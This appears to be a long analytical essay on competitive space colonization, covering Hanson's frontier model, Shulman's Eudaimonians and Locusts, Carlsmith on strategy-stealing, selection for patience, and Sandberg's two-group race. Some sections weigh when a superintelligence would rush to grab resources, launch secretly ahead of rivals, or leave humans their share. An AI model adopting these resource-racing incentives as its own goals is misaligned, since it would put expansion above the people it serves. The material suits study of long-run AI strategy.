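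Colonists in a hurry may leave much of a star's energy and mass unused, because collecting most of its light or extracting its mass may take so long that the return is too low for them. The colonization wave also misses some good oases, because seeds cannot always tell which targets are free, and once most are occupied, searching for the rest uses more resources than it yields. Hanson's phrase "burning the commons" describes this pattern of use, but he does not calculate what share of all matter and energy the colonists consume.

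The pattern suggested an unusual explanation for why we see no signs of alien civilizations. Jugaku and Nishimura surveyed 230 nearby Sun-like stars and found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. Hanson argues that settlers may have come through long ago, used the most accessible resources and moved on, leaving the solar system untouched, whereas most people would conclude from the survey that nobody has settled around those stars. When another member of the mailing list asked where the artefacts were, Hanson (1998) replied in *Re* that such settlers may not stay long enough to build visible ones.

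It is easy to distrust an explanation in which the evidence has disappeared, and Hanson lists ways to test this one. There should be a wall of fresh activity where the front is now, perhaps very far away. Resources that support rapid growth should be rarer nearby than astronomers would expect from physics alone. Waste should remain where those resources used to be, along with abandoned launchers and the wreckage of seeds that failed on the way. Nobody had carried out these tests when he wrote, and the same observations can be explained with fewer assumptions if there were never any settlers.

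### Patience at a fixed place and along the wave

Although all this makes the colonists sound extremely impatient, they are, in the paper's words, infinitely patient about one class of investment. Short accounts of the model tend to omit this. Hanson's announcement of the paper mentions colonists who leave as soon as possible, and *Space races* summarizes the pressure to use ever more resources, but neither mentions the colonists' patience.

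Take the impatience first. Suppose that, in the illustration, a seed lands at its oasis a year late. Its colony can still send seeds to the same stars, timed to arrive on the same dates, but only by launching after 26 years of growth and not 27. It will have about 11% fewer seeds. A landing at a fixed place therefore loses value at the colony's own growth rate at the time of launch:

annual discount at a fixed place = R′(s)/R(s) = 3/27 ≈ 11%,

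where R′ is the yearly increase in resources. If that rate held for ten years, the landing would lose two-thirds of its value. A promise of one unit a year forever, payable at that oasis, would be worth about 9 units to the colonist, compared with 5 billion for the lone expander.

Hanson had already linked impatience to growth in *Re* (Hanson, 1996), a message about whether an intelligence would bother to leave its star. He argued that when agents with different discount rates compete, those whose rates match the feasible rate of growth come to dominate. If growth in a solar system stops, increasingly patient agents take over until even a voyage to another star looks attractive.

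A seed that lands one light year farther back has to send its own seeds one light year farther. At half the speed of light, the extra distance takes away two years of growth, at 11% a year, and adds another 10% in losses along the way. The total loss is about 32% per light year.

The frontier moves outward by 0.34 light years each year. If a payoff comes a year later but also arrives 0.34 light years farther out, it loses 11% for being late and gains 0.34 × 32%, which is also 11%, for being farther forward. The two effects cancel. This is no accident of the numbers. Write g for the colony's growth rate at launch, m for the rate at which seeds die per light year and w for the speed of the wave. The condition for the fastest frontier is then

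1/w = 1/v + m/g.

The left side is the number of years the wave takes to advance one light year. In the illustration it is 2.9 years, made up of 2 years in flight and 0.9 years at oases replacing the seeds that the journey destroys. Multiplying both sides by w and g gives

g = w(g/v + m).

The left side is what a payoff loses by coming a year later, and the right side is what it gains by keeping its place relative to the front for that year. Hanson proves that the two sides are equal throughout a steady wave, and concludes in Result 7 that colonists have "infinite patience" regarding investments whose returns keep up with the wave.

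Suppose a colony at the leading edge could either deliver one seed to that edge now or start a project that would deliver 1.1 seeds to the edge in 1,000 years, when it will be 344 light years farther out. The colony would choose the project. It would reject the project if the 1.1 seeds went to the edge's current location instead, because they would arrive centuries after the edge had moved on.

Few investments are of the first kind. A mine or a launcher stays where it is, and so does the harvest from a slowly developed star. Hanson suggests research as a possible exception because discoveries can be sent outward by radio faster than any settler can travel, though his model assumes there is nothing left to discover. A habit or design that descendants carry with them would also qualify. The colonist's discount rate therefore depends on where the payoff will arrive, so a single figure for how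 impatient the race makes colonists is misleading.

The 11% figure also comes entirely from the assumed growth of colonies. If colonies needed a hundred times as long to build up the same resources, they would stay for 2,700 years and discount at about 0.11% a year. If space were a hundred times safer and growth were unchanged, the stay and the 11% would remain the same, and only the hops and the speed of the wave would change. How hasty a frontier settler would be therefore depends on how quickly a colony can still grow when it launches, and the only evidence on that is engineering sketches such as Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury.

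The illustration holds only at the leading edge. Hanson notes that if the danger per light year is exactly constant, colonists behind the edge who care only about averages would always rather fly on than land among competitors, so none would ever land. Steady behaviour behind the edge requires the danger per light year to rise the farther a seed flies. The advantage of being close to the front then shrinks with each generation that falls behind, and colonists become somewhat less impatient about fixed places.

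### What Hanson left out

Hanson regards slower waves as perhaps the most serious omission. Other settlers could follow the first wave and live on the resources it ignored. They might come from the same home world or descend from first-wave colonists whose preferences had changed. If a second wave travels at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it covers less than half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49), and predictions based on the first wave alone may still be reasonable. A faster second wave would need a fuller analysis. Hanson accepted in 1999 that a second wave was likely, and perhaps a third and a fourth, and that life that stays behind would eventually fill everything in. The first wave might therefore leave regions empty only temporarily.

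The paper also leaves out cooperation among colonies. Colonists might agree on property rights, or at least avoid aiming at the same star. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson suggests that intense competition could produce cooperation, in narrow "threads" of related colonies that divide targets among themselves and exclude outsiders. Wei Dai, another member of the mailing list, proposed that cooperating regions would race only along their borders and leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

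In Hanson's model, colonists care only about the average number of survivors. This is sensible when thousands of seeds face separate dangers, but less so when a single danger, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with an alien colonization wave, could strike a whole region at once. Hanson also leaves open how the preferences of colonists far behind the front would drift once nothing selects for speed.

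The last item on his list is what the earliest colonists should do and when they should leave. He says a model of this early stage would have to include improving technology and caution about risk, both of which he had set aside.

### A superintelligence still at its origin

That gap matters for a superintelligence deciding how to treat the humans around it, because it would be at the very start of any settlement. Hanson's colonists are hasty because thousands of generations of competition have removed the patient ones. A superintelligence that has never launched a probe has not been through that selection, so its preferences would come from its training and its makers' choices. Similarly, the toads that people released in Queensland came from a population that hardly travelled, and toads that travelled farther appeared at the front only after decades of spreading.

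A superintelligence could still deliberately adopt a frontier settler's preferences. Hanson says his analysis might guide the first colonists if they already had the values selection will favour, or wanted their descendants to be the ones selected. Even then, his results imply that they should stay at home until growth there begins to slow. An AI that did this might be very eager for resources during its period of rapid growth, but so would a lone expander. It would face pressure from rivals only if there were rivals able to launch.

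In *Re*, a further message to the list, Hanson (2000) grants that a single colonizing agency at the origin could assign property rights to distant places and take its time. He sees a danger that a few "sooners" will slip out ahead of the official settlers. Such a breakaway is less of a threat while the home system is still growing and innovating quickly, because later and better-equipped ships could overrun it.

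The mathematics also changes at the origin, because the steady wave exists only far from the starting point, where the front is nearly flat and each hop is short compared with the distance already covered. Averaging over many seeds makes no sense for an agent whose whole existence depends on one star system, and such an agent might reasonably accept delay in exchange for greater safety.

In Hanson's equation for U, a landing has value only through the later landings it makes possible, so an oasis far behind the front is worth almost nothing. A superintelligence that wanted matter and energy for something other than launching seeds would still value that oasis after the front had passed, and the 11% discount would not describe its preferences.

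## Whether patient settlers can keep pace with the fastest

A race for the frontier could favor speed so strongly that only settlers who want nothing else reach distant stars. But if patient settlers can travel as fast as anyone, they might only have to postpone their other aims until the front has moved on.

### Life at the edge and behind it

The frontier in Hanson's 2008 chapter is "hardscrapple", a word for a tough life without luxuries. He expects that after hundreds of thousands of years of racing, the colonists there will have the best technology physics allows but live about as hard as wild animals do, or as most people did when they could barely feed themselves. They will put little into anything that doesn't speed up growth or travel. He expects no idle gods indulging their whims and no computers the size of solar systems. Hanson thinks the colonists could still find nobility and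 happiness in such lives, which would seem ordinary to them. His forecast need only fit 5% of our descendants, so the others could live quite differently.

Many of those others might live in the interior. Suppose a colony's main launch leaves a little of what it has built, and a few colonists give up on the edge and stay to develop what is left. The region soon fills up if some stay at every oasis, and a little later if they stay at only a few, because those few must first send seeds to their empty neighbours. Hanson says selection at the edge works only weakly against leaving anyone behind.

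Selection acts only weakly against lineages that leave resources behind, as the earlier illustration shows, in which colonies stay 27 years and hop 30 light years. A lineage that leaves 1% of its resources at every oasis advances about 0.1% more slowly than the fastest. After 100,000 light years it is about 105 light years behind, or three to four hops, so selection would eventually remove it from the edge. A lineage that leaves a millionth falls behind by a hundredth of a light year over the same distance. A colony in the illustration launches about 20 seeds. Twenty of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes would weigh 300 tonnes, and a millionth of that is 300 grams, the weight of ten of their seeds.

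These small leftovers decide who fills the interior, because Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis costs more to conquer than it is worth. Whoever stays first can keep it. If f is a type's share of the leading edge and s is the fraction of oases where it leaves people who will develop them, then its share of the interior is roughly

f × s / (the sum of f × s over all types).

If one type makes up 10% of the edge and leaves people at half its oases, while everyone else leaves people at 1% of theirs, the first type ends up with 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%, of the interior. The formula leaves out later spread into empty neighbouring systems, which would favour whoever settled down earliest.

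This argument doesn't show that the people who stay behind will be humane, or even patient. Selection at the edge works against staying put, so Hanson expects their habits to be somewhat arbitrary, depending on the details of how colonists' behaviour is encoded and varies. Selection among those who stay might later favour some habits over others, but he doesn't try to work out which.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

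In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that settlers with humane aims could deliberately compete for the frontier and lose almost nothing to the fastest settlers. He imagines two civilizations that start near each other, at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Values like theirs, which prize growing and consuming resources with no further use for what is gained, are now often called locust values. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, the Eudaimonians could do little about it. But if the two split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result would be half as good for the Eudaimonians as having it all to themselves.

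Shulman's Eudaimonians behave like Locusts until they reach the farthest galaxies they can, and only then start producing welfare. Until then, their probes differ from the Locusts' only in carrying extra instructions. These could be very short, perhaps just an order to obey later messages from behind the frontier. Either kind of probe needs an AI to run it, star charts and a vast library of engineering, so Shulman supposes that the instructions might add only a billionth to the data on board. Since data storage may be a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by only about a trillionth.

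At that rate, by the time the Locusts have gone 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians are a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Shulman expects this lag to be negligible next to much larger chance effects, such as meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars. If each side's arrival time at a given star varies randomly by about a year, the Eudaimonians still get there first about 49.7% of the time, despite being four days slower on average.

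A lead that small could still be decisive in an endless universe, because it would keep growing until the Locusts had surrounded their rivals. If the two start ten light years apart, the Locusts must travel 10 trillion light years to gain ten light years on their rivals. That is about 600 times as far as anything launched today can ever get, according to Ord's calculation of the reachable universe. Shulman concludes that the opportunity for selection is limited.

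Selection would have even less opportunity to act if probes flew directly from the Sun. But probes that stop to rebuild every million light years go through 10,000 generations over 10 billion light years. That is plenty for selection to eliminate a lineage with a real handicap, although losing a trillionth of its speed would not matter.

Hanson's selection argument also depends on a supply of new variants. Living things make copying errors all the time, but a probe can compare several copies of its instructions and repair any that have changed, so Shulman expects substantive mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer. This protects the Eudaimonians from turning into Locusts, but not from Locusts that somebody built on purpose. A commenter under Shulman's post doubted that anyone would add a humane payload that didn't benefit its makers. Someone replied that launching the first seeds takes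 an enormous effort, and that few people would support a machine that only copies itself.

### Knowing when to stop burning

Shulman last considers what happens behind the front, where locusts would do anything that might help, however wasteful. They might take apart a whole solar system to build rockets with one chance in ten trillion of reaching the frontier. Eudaimonians would do the same only as long as they expected to claim more than they used up. To justify those rockets, success would have to bring in more than ten trillion systems, about as many as there are in a hundred large galaxies. Once less than that was left to claim, the Eudaimonians would stop and keep what they had.

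Settlers might keep a good deal even if they went on burning until late in their expansion, because much of a sphere's volume lies near its surface. If they burned everything they passed until they had covered nine-tenths of the distance to the farthest galaxies, the last tenth would still contain 27% of the volume.

In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that settlers who hold a large fraction of the initial frontier can end up with a large fraction of whatever is left unburned. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use an oasis for their own ends only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He warned that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

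That is true, but the programming has to be right before the launch. The probe must pursue growth for billions of years and then give it up, possibly with nobody near enough to correct it. If the Eudaimonians get this switch slightly wrong, they will have launched Locusts. The instructions may weigh next to nothing, but writing and testing them takes time, and a rival without these concerns could launch while the Eudaimonians were still testing.

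### Strategy-stealing and its exceptions

Shulman's plan is an example of strategy-stealing, which means copying a rival's methods of gaining resources but using the resources for one's own aims. The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Writers on AI had taken up the idea by 2017, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote an essay on it in 2019. The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage in a competition, because they can do whatever their rivals do.

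The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this assumption in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* In his standard case, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible competes with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Both need resources first, so they can fight or bargain in exactly the same way until the end, when they turn their resources into happiness or paperclips.

He thinks locusts may break the symmetry. Suppose two settlers arrive in a galaxy, and either could burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker or a utilitarian would hate to do this, because each wants the galaxy for something, but a locust wouldn't mind. If the next galaxy is 3 million light years away and the usual speed is half the speed of light, the trip takes 6 million years, and the locust arrives about 60,000 years early.

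The disagreement with Shulman therefore depends on how much speed a settler can gain by burning resources. If burning a galaxy adds a trillionth to a probe's speed, the humane settler can refuse and arrive days late. If it adds 1%, the settler must either burn the galaxy too or lose the next one, along with everything beyond it. Burning it is worthwhile as long as much more lies ahead than behind, but the settler then destroys part of what it was racing for, while the locust gives up nothing it values. Carlsmith says the outcome depends on the physics of space colonization, in which he is no expert.

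Carlsmith distinguishes the locust's burning from the ordinary waste of a race, in which everyone would prefer to go slower and could all benefit from an agreement. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker could agree not to burn galaxies, but a locust has no reason to join the agreement because it likes burning them.

The talk includes exceptions besides locusts, and none of them requires a rival with locust values. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer methods it can copy, and one that must protect fragile humans has a weak spot its rivals lack. A rival may not care whether its successors keep its values, so it can skip the work of making sure they do. An agent that never stops to reflect may also gain time, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards. A promise to leave humans their resources is a constraint of the same kind, and how much it disadvantages an agent in a race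 depends on how large those resources are compared with everything else within reach.

In answer to a question, Carlsmith conceded that the locust example is "a little cheat-sy", because he had picked, out of all possible value systems, the one that places intrinsic value on what others hope to avoid. A real contest will include only the values that somebody builds or that evolve along the way, and pure locusts may not be among them. He also came to regret the word "locust" because it implies that such beings are pests. They would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and he leaves open whether they might be conscious.

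### Holding a star once it is settled

Patient settlers also have to keep what they reach. Carlsmith worries about locusts that attack, because a settler facing them may have to spend much of its wealth on weapons, and no treaty would end the arms race.

A commenter on the talk thought the danger was smaller and put the chance that space is "defense dominant" at perhaps 80%, meaning that whoever reaches some resources first can easily keep others from taking them. Leaving locusts entirely unchecked would then lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter reasoned that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so an owner could defend itself with a small fraction of its resources, and an attacker would have to send far more to overcome that defence. Hanson makes much the same assumption in his 2008 chapter.

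The 20% figure is a rough personal judgement, based on the assumption that nearly everything is lost if attack is easier than defence and nearly nothing is lost if defence is easier. But defence helps only those who have already arrived. If a settled star is easy to hold, getting there first is worth more, so secure ownership may intensify the race, even though an owner who can hold a star safely for a trillion years has no need to hurry after arriving.

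The same commenter offered a counterargument. The most efficient structures, such as huge arrays of collectors, may be too big to dodge incoming fire. If so, an owner who wants security has to build something smaller or less efficient, so defence also reduces output. A settler who can't count on holding a star for that long can still use it quickly, as one of the replies under Shulman's post suggested for computation. The threat of attack would then make even a humane settler behave impatiently.

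Attackers may also be able to destroy what they can't capture. Hanson allows that long-distance weapons able to wreck an oasis might take few resources to build, although they would bring the attacker none. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk mentioned setting off stellar explosions and collapsing matter into black holes. The worst case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a patch of space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it meets. The commenter put the chance that someone could cause this at around 40%, based on reports from well-informed people. If so, a group with few resources could ruin the universe for everyone, and neither speed nor local defence would protect the others.

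Another reply under the talk listed vacuum decay and the race to launch probes as serious failures of strategy-stealing. Those who want to think first about where to go and what to allow may start late, which would give them less chance to put safeguards in place everywhere, including against locusts. This handicap applies at the start, before there is a frontier.

### When selection favours patience

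So far, patience has looked like something settlers must protect from competition. Economists who model how preferences evolve often find that competition produces it.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, summarize a result they published in 1992. In their model, each trader saves a fraction of her wealth every year and spreads the savings over bets on what will happen next. If one trader saves at least as large a fraction as any other and bets according to the true probabilities, and no other trader's rule for saving and betting does as well, that trader eventually owns everything. Suppose two traders earn the same returns, but one saves 95% of her wealth each year and the other 94%. Her wealth relative to his grows by a factor of 0.95/0.94, or about 1.1%, a year. If they start out equal, she owns 99.5% of their combined wealth after 500 years.

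A high savings rate goes with patience. In the simplest case, a trader who saves 95% values a payoff next year at 95% of the same payoff today, a discount rate of about 5.3%. This selection doesn't require births or deaths. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), the traders live forever and the market moves wealth from one to another, so the model is easier to apply to a group of long-lived AIs than a model of animals would be.

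But patience doesn't always win. Survival also depends on accurate beliefs, so a patient trader who bets badly can still be ruined. Blume and Easley add that the result can fail if traders can't insure against some events. When foolish optimists push up the price of an asset, sensible traders may rationally decide to save less and consume more, which can eventually drive them out of the market.

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) reaches an even stronger conclusion about patience between generations. It models a population that has grown to the largest size its environment can support. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) explains that a generation's patience in such a population shows up in how much it saves for the next. The agents who survive selection act as if they gave the welfare of every later generation the same weight as their own.

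Humans discount the future, and Rogers (1994) offers a reason in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so a parent who gives up something now for a child's benefit a generation later breaks even genetically only if the child gains twice as much. This makes the evolved discount rate ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. A probe that copies itself exactly passes on everything, so the factor of two disappears.

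In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) drew the same lesson for the far future, although he credited the factor of two to Hansson and Stuart. He expected "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", agents that reproduce without sex and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. He published the model of hurried colonists a year later.

The two forecasts are compatible because, as Hanson argued in 1996, selection favours discount rates that match the possible rate of growth. Colonies at an expanding edge can still grow quickly. Hansson and Stuart's population can't grow, so an agent there gains nothing by having resources sooner. The descendants of those who stayed behind might therefore become extremely patient, given enough time and competition.

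This kind of patience does not protect against locust values. A trader who wins by saving the most also enjoys the least of her wealth, and one who saved everything forever would be a kind of locust. Shulman's Eudaimonians can match such a rival only by saving everything too, until the race is over. The economists' results therefore give some reason to expect the winners to think far ahead, but much less reason to expect them ever to use what they have won.

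In other models, selection rewards impatience. Levine, Modica, Weinschelbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Impatience*, acknowledge that evolution strongly favours the patient in many models, but they study a game between farmers and sheriffs in which impatience can evolve. In general, a threat of later punishment does little to deter someone who barely cares about the future. If rivals control each other by threats, the impatient ones may have to give up less.

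Some evidence from human history fits selection for patience. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2022) argues that such selection is key to explaining why interest rates have fallen for centuries. But this selection looks far from finished. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson (2018) points out that investments have long earned more than the economy's rate of growth, so a patient organization could gain a lot of future influence from a small investment. If an endowment earned 5% a year and reinvested it all while the economy grew by 2%, its share of the economy would grow nearly two million times larger in 500 years, as long as it stayed too small to affect returns. Hanson asks why no nation, religion or firm does this, and leans towards the view that cultures have not yet found reliable ways to make long-term plans or to trust people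 with the money.

He expects this to change. In *Long Views Are Coming*, another 2018 post, he predicts that competition will eventually produce organizations that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these organizations will come to dominate. He calls this a "race to the top" because each group gains by learning to plan further ahead.

In a later post, *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson adds that people who care about the distant future should worry more about competition than others do. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last another year but is less likely to last for decades. For the same reason, a settler who plans to use its stars a billion years from now has to care about small differences in speed that a short-sighted one could ignore.

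## Two groups racing from the same starting point

Small differences in speed matter most when rivals leave the same place for the same stars, as two AIs, countries or companies on Earth would. The closest model of their race is Sandberg's *Space races*, in which two groups with mature technology start from one solar system and each try to claim as much of the universe as possible. Hanson's colonists outrun one another over thousands of generations, but in Sandberg's model the first launch may decide most of the contest. The outcome therefore depends on what each group has before it launches.

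### How resources become speed

Sandberg assumes that both groups can turn matter entirely into energy. Suppose a group has resources of mass R and makes a fraction f of them into probes of mass m. It gets N = fR/m probes and has (1 − f)R left to power them. Bringing one probe up to speed takes an energy of

(γ − 1)mc²,

where c is the speed of light and γ is a number that equals 1 for a probe at rest and grows without limit as the probe approaches light speed. If the group spends all its remaining mass on acceleration, then

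(γ − 1)fRc² = (1 − f)Rc², so γ = 1/f.

Since v = c√(1 − 1/γ²), the speed of the probes is

v = c√(1 − f²).

A group that makes 90% of its resources into probes can send them at only 44% of light speed. The probes reach 87% if the group uses half its resources to make them, and 99.5% if it uses a tenth. Going from 87% to 99.5% therefore reduces the number of probes by four-fifths.

Faster probes also have to be heavier if they brake with rockets. Even with a perfect rocket, whose exhaust is pure light, a probe at 87% of light speed must weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its payload. At 99.5%, it must weigh about 20 times as much.

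### Why the richer group wins every target

Suppose both groups send the same number of identical probes to the same targets. Since f = Nm/R, each group's γ is R/(Nm), so a group with 1.5 times the resources gets 1.5 times the γ. Sandberg concludes that the group with more resources wins everything, because it can match every probe its rival sends and use its remaining resources to make its own probes faster.

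Suppose one group holds 60% of the solar system's resources and the other holds 40%, and each turns 20% of the total into probes. The weaker group's probes then travel at 87% of light speed (γ = 2) and the stronger group's at 94% (γ = 3). The stronger group reaches a star 1,000 light years away in 1,061 years, 94 years before the weaker group, which takes 1,155. If the split were 51 to 49 and the weaker group again turned half its resources into probes, the stronger group would still arrive 14 years earlier.

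A two-point difference in resources can thus decide which group gets everything and which gets nothing. This holds only if the groups have equal technology, start at the same time and can each see what the other is doing, which Sandberg calls transparency.

### What the weaker group can do

The weaker group can send fewer, faster probes. If the group with 40% makes only 10% into probes, its γ rises to 4 and its speed to 97% of light speed. It then reaches half of the original targets first if the stronger group has spread its probes over all of them. If the stronger group finds out, it can concentrate on the same half and win there, but it may have to leave other targets until later. The weaker group must therefore hide its choice or make it unpredictable, and Sandberg expects secrecy and randomized strategies to be important.

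The weaker group can also leave early. Sandberg argues that rational groups may wait until their technology has stopped improving, because later ships would overtake earlier ones. But the weaker group would lose the race that follows, so it has a reason to leave secretly before then. In the 60–40 example, it needs a head start of about 11 months to win a star 10 light years away, 94 years to win one at 1,000 light years and 94,000 years at a million. A secret early launch is therefore most useful for nearby targets. With a large enough head start, a group could also settle galaxies that its rival can no longer reach by the time it sets out, because space is expanding.

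The stronger group's advantage shrinks as both sides approach the speed of light. If the weaker group turned only 1% of its resources into probes, and the stronger group sent the same number, the weaker group's probes would arrive about ten days later on a 1,000-year journey, a gap that luck could easily close.

Collisions with dust and gas may also set a top speed. Sandberg calculates that thin interstellar gas would heat a cube one metre across to the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, or 99.7% of light speed. A long, narrow probe could go faster, but its speed would still be limited. Once both groups can reach the limit, extra resources no longer make a probe faster, and each group is gambling that its own probe will arrive first or that its rival's will fail on the way. Sandberg compares the probes to lottery tickets, with the odds given by the ratio of the groups' resources.

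A group with 51% of the resources can take everything below the speed limit, but at the limit it can expect to win only slightly more than half of the contested targets. The weaker group may have good reason to launch probes that will probably fail, since a small chance at a star is better than none. The stronger group can also use spare resources to secure the safest targets, leaving the weaker group with the risky ones.

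### Why neither group invades the other

Arriving first is decisive only if the winner can keep what it reaches. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed resource, because the owner could respond with a scorched-earth tactic. A group that can turn matter into energy can disperse its resources before an invader takes them, so the invader would spend resources on the attack and gain nothing. The threat is believable because an owner about to lose everything would be no worse off for carrying it out.

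Sandberg notes that the threat wouldn't deter an invader who wants something other than resources, such as to eliminate the rival. An invader might also strike too quickly for the owner to destroy anything, since even a very advanced civilization could need a long time to disperse the mass of a star.

The resources needed for fighting should also deter invaders. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) concludes that in a war between two galaxies, defence would take far fewer resources than attack if both sides were equally capable and equally paranoid.

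Two groups in the same solar system lack that protection. They are minutes or hours apart at light speed, and the stronger one could attack before either had launched anything. Sandberg's model leaves out such an attack, so it applies best to rivals who already deter each other at home.

### Gathering nearby resources first

The weaker group has one more option, which Sandberg calls the near-far strategy. In his example, group 1 has 80% of a solar system's resources and launches directly toward a destination 200 light years away. It travels at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 has the other 20%. If it also launched directly, it would travel at 55% of light speed and take 361 years.

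Instead, group 2 first sends probes to the nearest stars. If ρ is the density of resources in space and v₂ is the group's speed, then after t years it controls

(4π/3)ρ(v₂t)³.

Sandberg sets ρ at 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light year. The total gathered grows with the cube of the time spent gathering, so a short delay brings in a lot. According to his formula, gathering for about 12 years is best. By then group 2 controls a region 6.6 light years in radius, which holds nearly five solar systems' worth of resources, or about six times what group 1 started with. It uses these to travel at more than 98% of light speed and arrives 214 years after the start, 26 years ahead of group 1. Group 2 loses if it gathers for less than 7 years, because it is still too slow, or for more than 40, because it can't make up the lost time.

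The example assumes that group 2 can use each new star immediately. Sandberg warns that a long set-up time could defeat the strategy, and cites an estimate of about 40 years from his earlier work with Armstrong. Adding 40 years delays group 2's arrival to year 254, so group 1 wins. The strategy works better over longer distances. By the same formula, group 2 would reach a target 2,000 light years away more than 300 years before group 1, even with the extra 40 years.

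The probes in the example are also extremely heavy. Their speeds imply that together they weigh as much as all the solar system's resources, and the formula leaves out the resources needed to make them. If the probes weighed a hundredth as much, both groups could travel at nearly light speed, and group 2 would arrive only about 11 weeks late if it launched directly. It would then have no reason to spend years gathering resources for so short a trip, although it might for a trip of a billion light years.

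Group 1 could prevent all this by sending its own, faster probes to the nearby stars, claiming them, and only then launching at distant targets. Sandberg calls Group 1's failure to do this a major strategic mistake. The richer group still wins if it is attentive, but it has to take the nearest resources first. For two groups on Earth, the nearest unclaimed resources are in the solar system.

### The cost of a year's delay against a local rival

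Sandberg fixes each group's resources at the start, so his model does not show what a group loses if it stops growing for a year while its rival continues. The following estimate is an illustration and does not come from his report.

Suppose two groups have equal resources, and both are growing at a continuous rate of g a year. At some later date they divide the future in proportion to what they hold, as the odds at the speed limit suggest they might. If one of them pauses for d years, it ends up with e^(−gd) times as much as its rival, and its share of the total is

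e^(−gd) / (1 + e^(−gd)).

For a short pause this is about ½ − gd/4. The group has lost gd/4 of the whole prize, which is gd/2 of the half it would otherwise have received. Its annual cost of delay is therefore

g/2.

If resources double every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69, and a racing group loses about 35% a year by delaying, compared with one part in five billion for the lone expander.

A doubling time of one year would be very fast, but it has some support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses official tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Today, extra factories are of little use without extra workers, but a fully automated economy could build its own workers and reinvest almost everything it makes. Binder finds that its output would double roughly every year with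 the production methods of 2017, and in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because robots and automated factories would be scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

The cost of delay is different at each of these speeds:

| Doubling time | Growth rate g | Annual cost of a short delay | Share left after pausing for a full year |
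|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | 1.5% | 49% |
| 4 years | 17% | 9% | 46% |
| 20 months | 42% | 21% | 40% |
| 1 year | 69% | 35% | 33% |

Binder's calculation covers industry on Earth, and nobody has comparable data for factories on asteroids. It also leaves out new technology, and that could make growth much faster. If resources doubled every month, a one-month pause would cut a group's share from a half to a third.

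When groups are unequal in size, each loses at a rate of g(1 − s), where s is its share of the resources. With yearly doubling, a group with 20% of the resources loses at a rate of 55% a year, and one with 80% loses at 14%. The smaller group therefore has more reason to hurry. Adding rivals also increases the pressure, since each of ten equal groups would lose at a rate of 62% a year.

These figures would be wrong if the richer group took everything, as in Sandberg's basic model. The leader could then safely pause for

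ln(R₁/R₂)/g

years, where R₁ and R₂ are the two groups' resources. With yearly doubling, a 60–40 split gives the leader about seven months, and an 80–20 split gives it two years. Binder makes the same calculation in reverse and points out that a two-year head start means four times the production. Up to that limit the leader loses nothing by waiting, and beyond it the leader loses everything. Two exactly equal groups could not afford any delay at all.

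The 35% is the loss to a group that stops altogether. If a single machine arrives a year late, its value to the group falls by an even larger percentage, as it would for a lone expander during its build-up.

### When the pressure ends

The pressure fades if one group pulls far ahead, since g(1 − s) approaches zero as s approaches 1. A group with 99% of the resources would lose at a rate of only 0.7% a year even with yearly doubling. But if both groups grow at the same rate, neither pulls ahead, and the pressure continues as long as the growth does.

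Yearly doubling can't last very long, because electricity use would reach the Sun's entire output in about 47 years. As the growth rate g falls, so does g/2. Once both groups have run out of room to grow, a group that pauses keeps the same resources relative to its rival.

The two groups might still race to launch. If they are equal and their probes travel at top speed, a probe that leaves a year late arrives a year late and loses the target. But this stage could be brief, since by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures a completed swarm could launch all its light probes within hours. Once each target has a probe on the way that nothing can overtake, the groups at home can't change who gets there first.

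An equal rival could therefore make a superintelligence extremely hasty for some decades, but the haste would end once the claims were settled, perhaps billions of years before the farthest probes arrived. A superintelligence already far ahead of every rival would not have this reason to hurry, even at the start.

### Whether an early lead would last

If a small lead in space industry soon becomes permanent, the period of high pressure could be much shorter than 47 years, but every month would matter more. If followers can catch up, the loss from a delay is smaller than g/2 implies.

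Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this question for countries. Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size, so the American economy would stay about eight times as large as the British one. But AI might make growth accelerate, because output could buy more AI workers, who would produce more output. In the essay's simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy, so the largest country pulls away from the rest.

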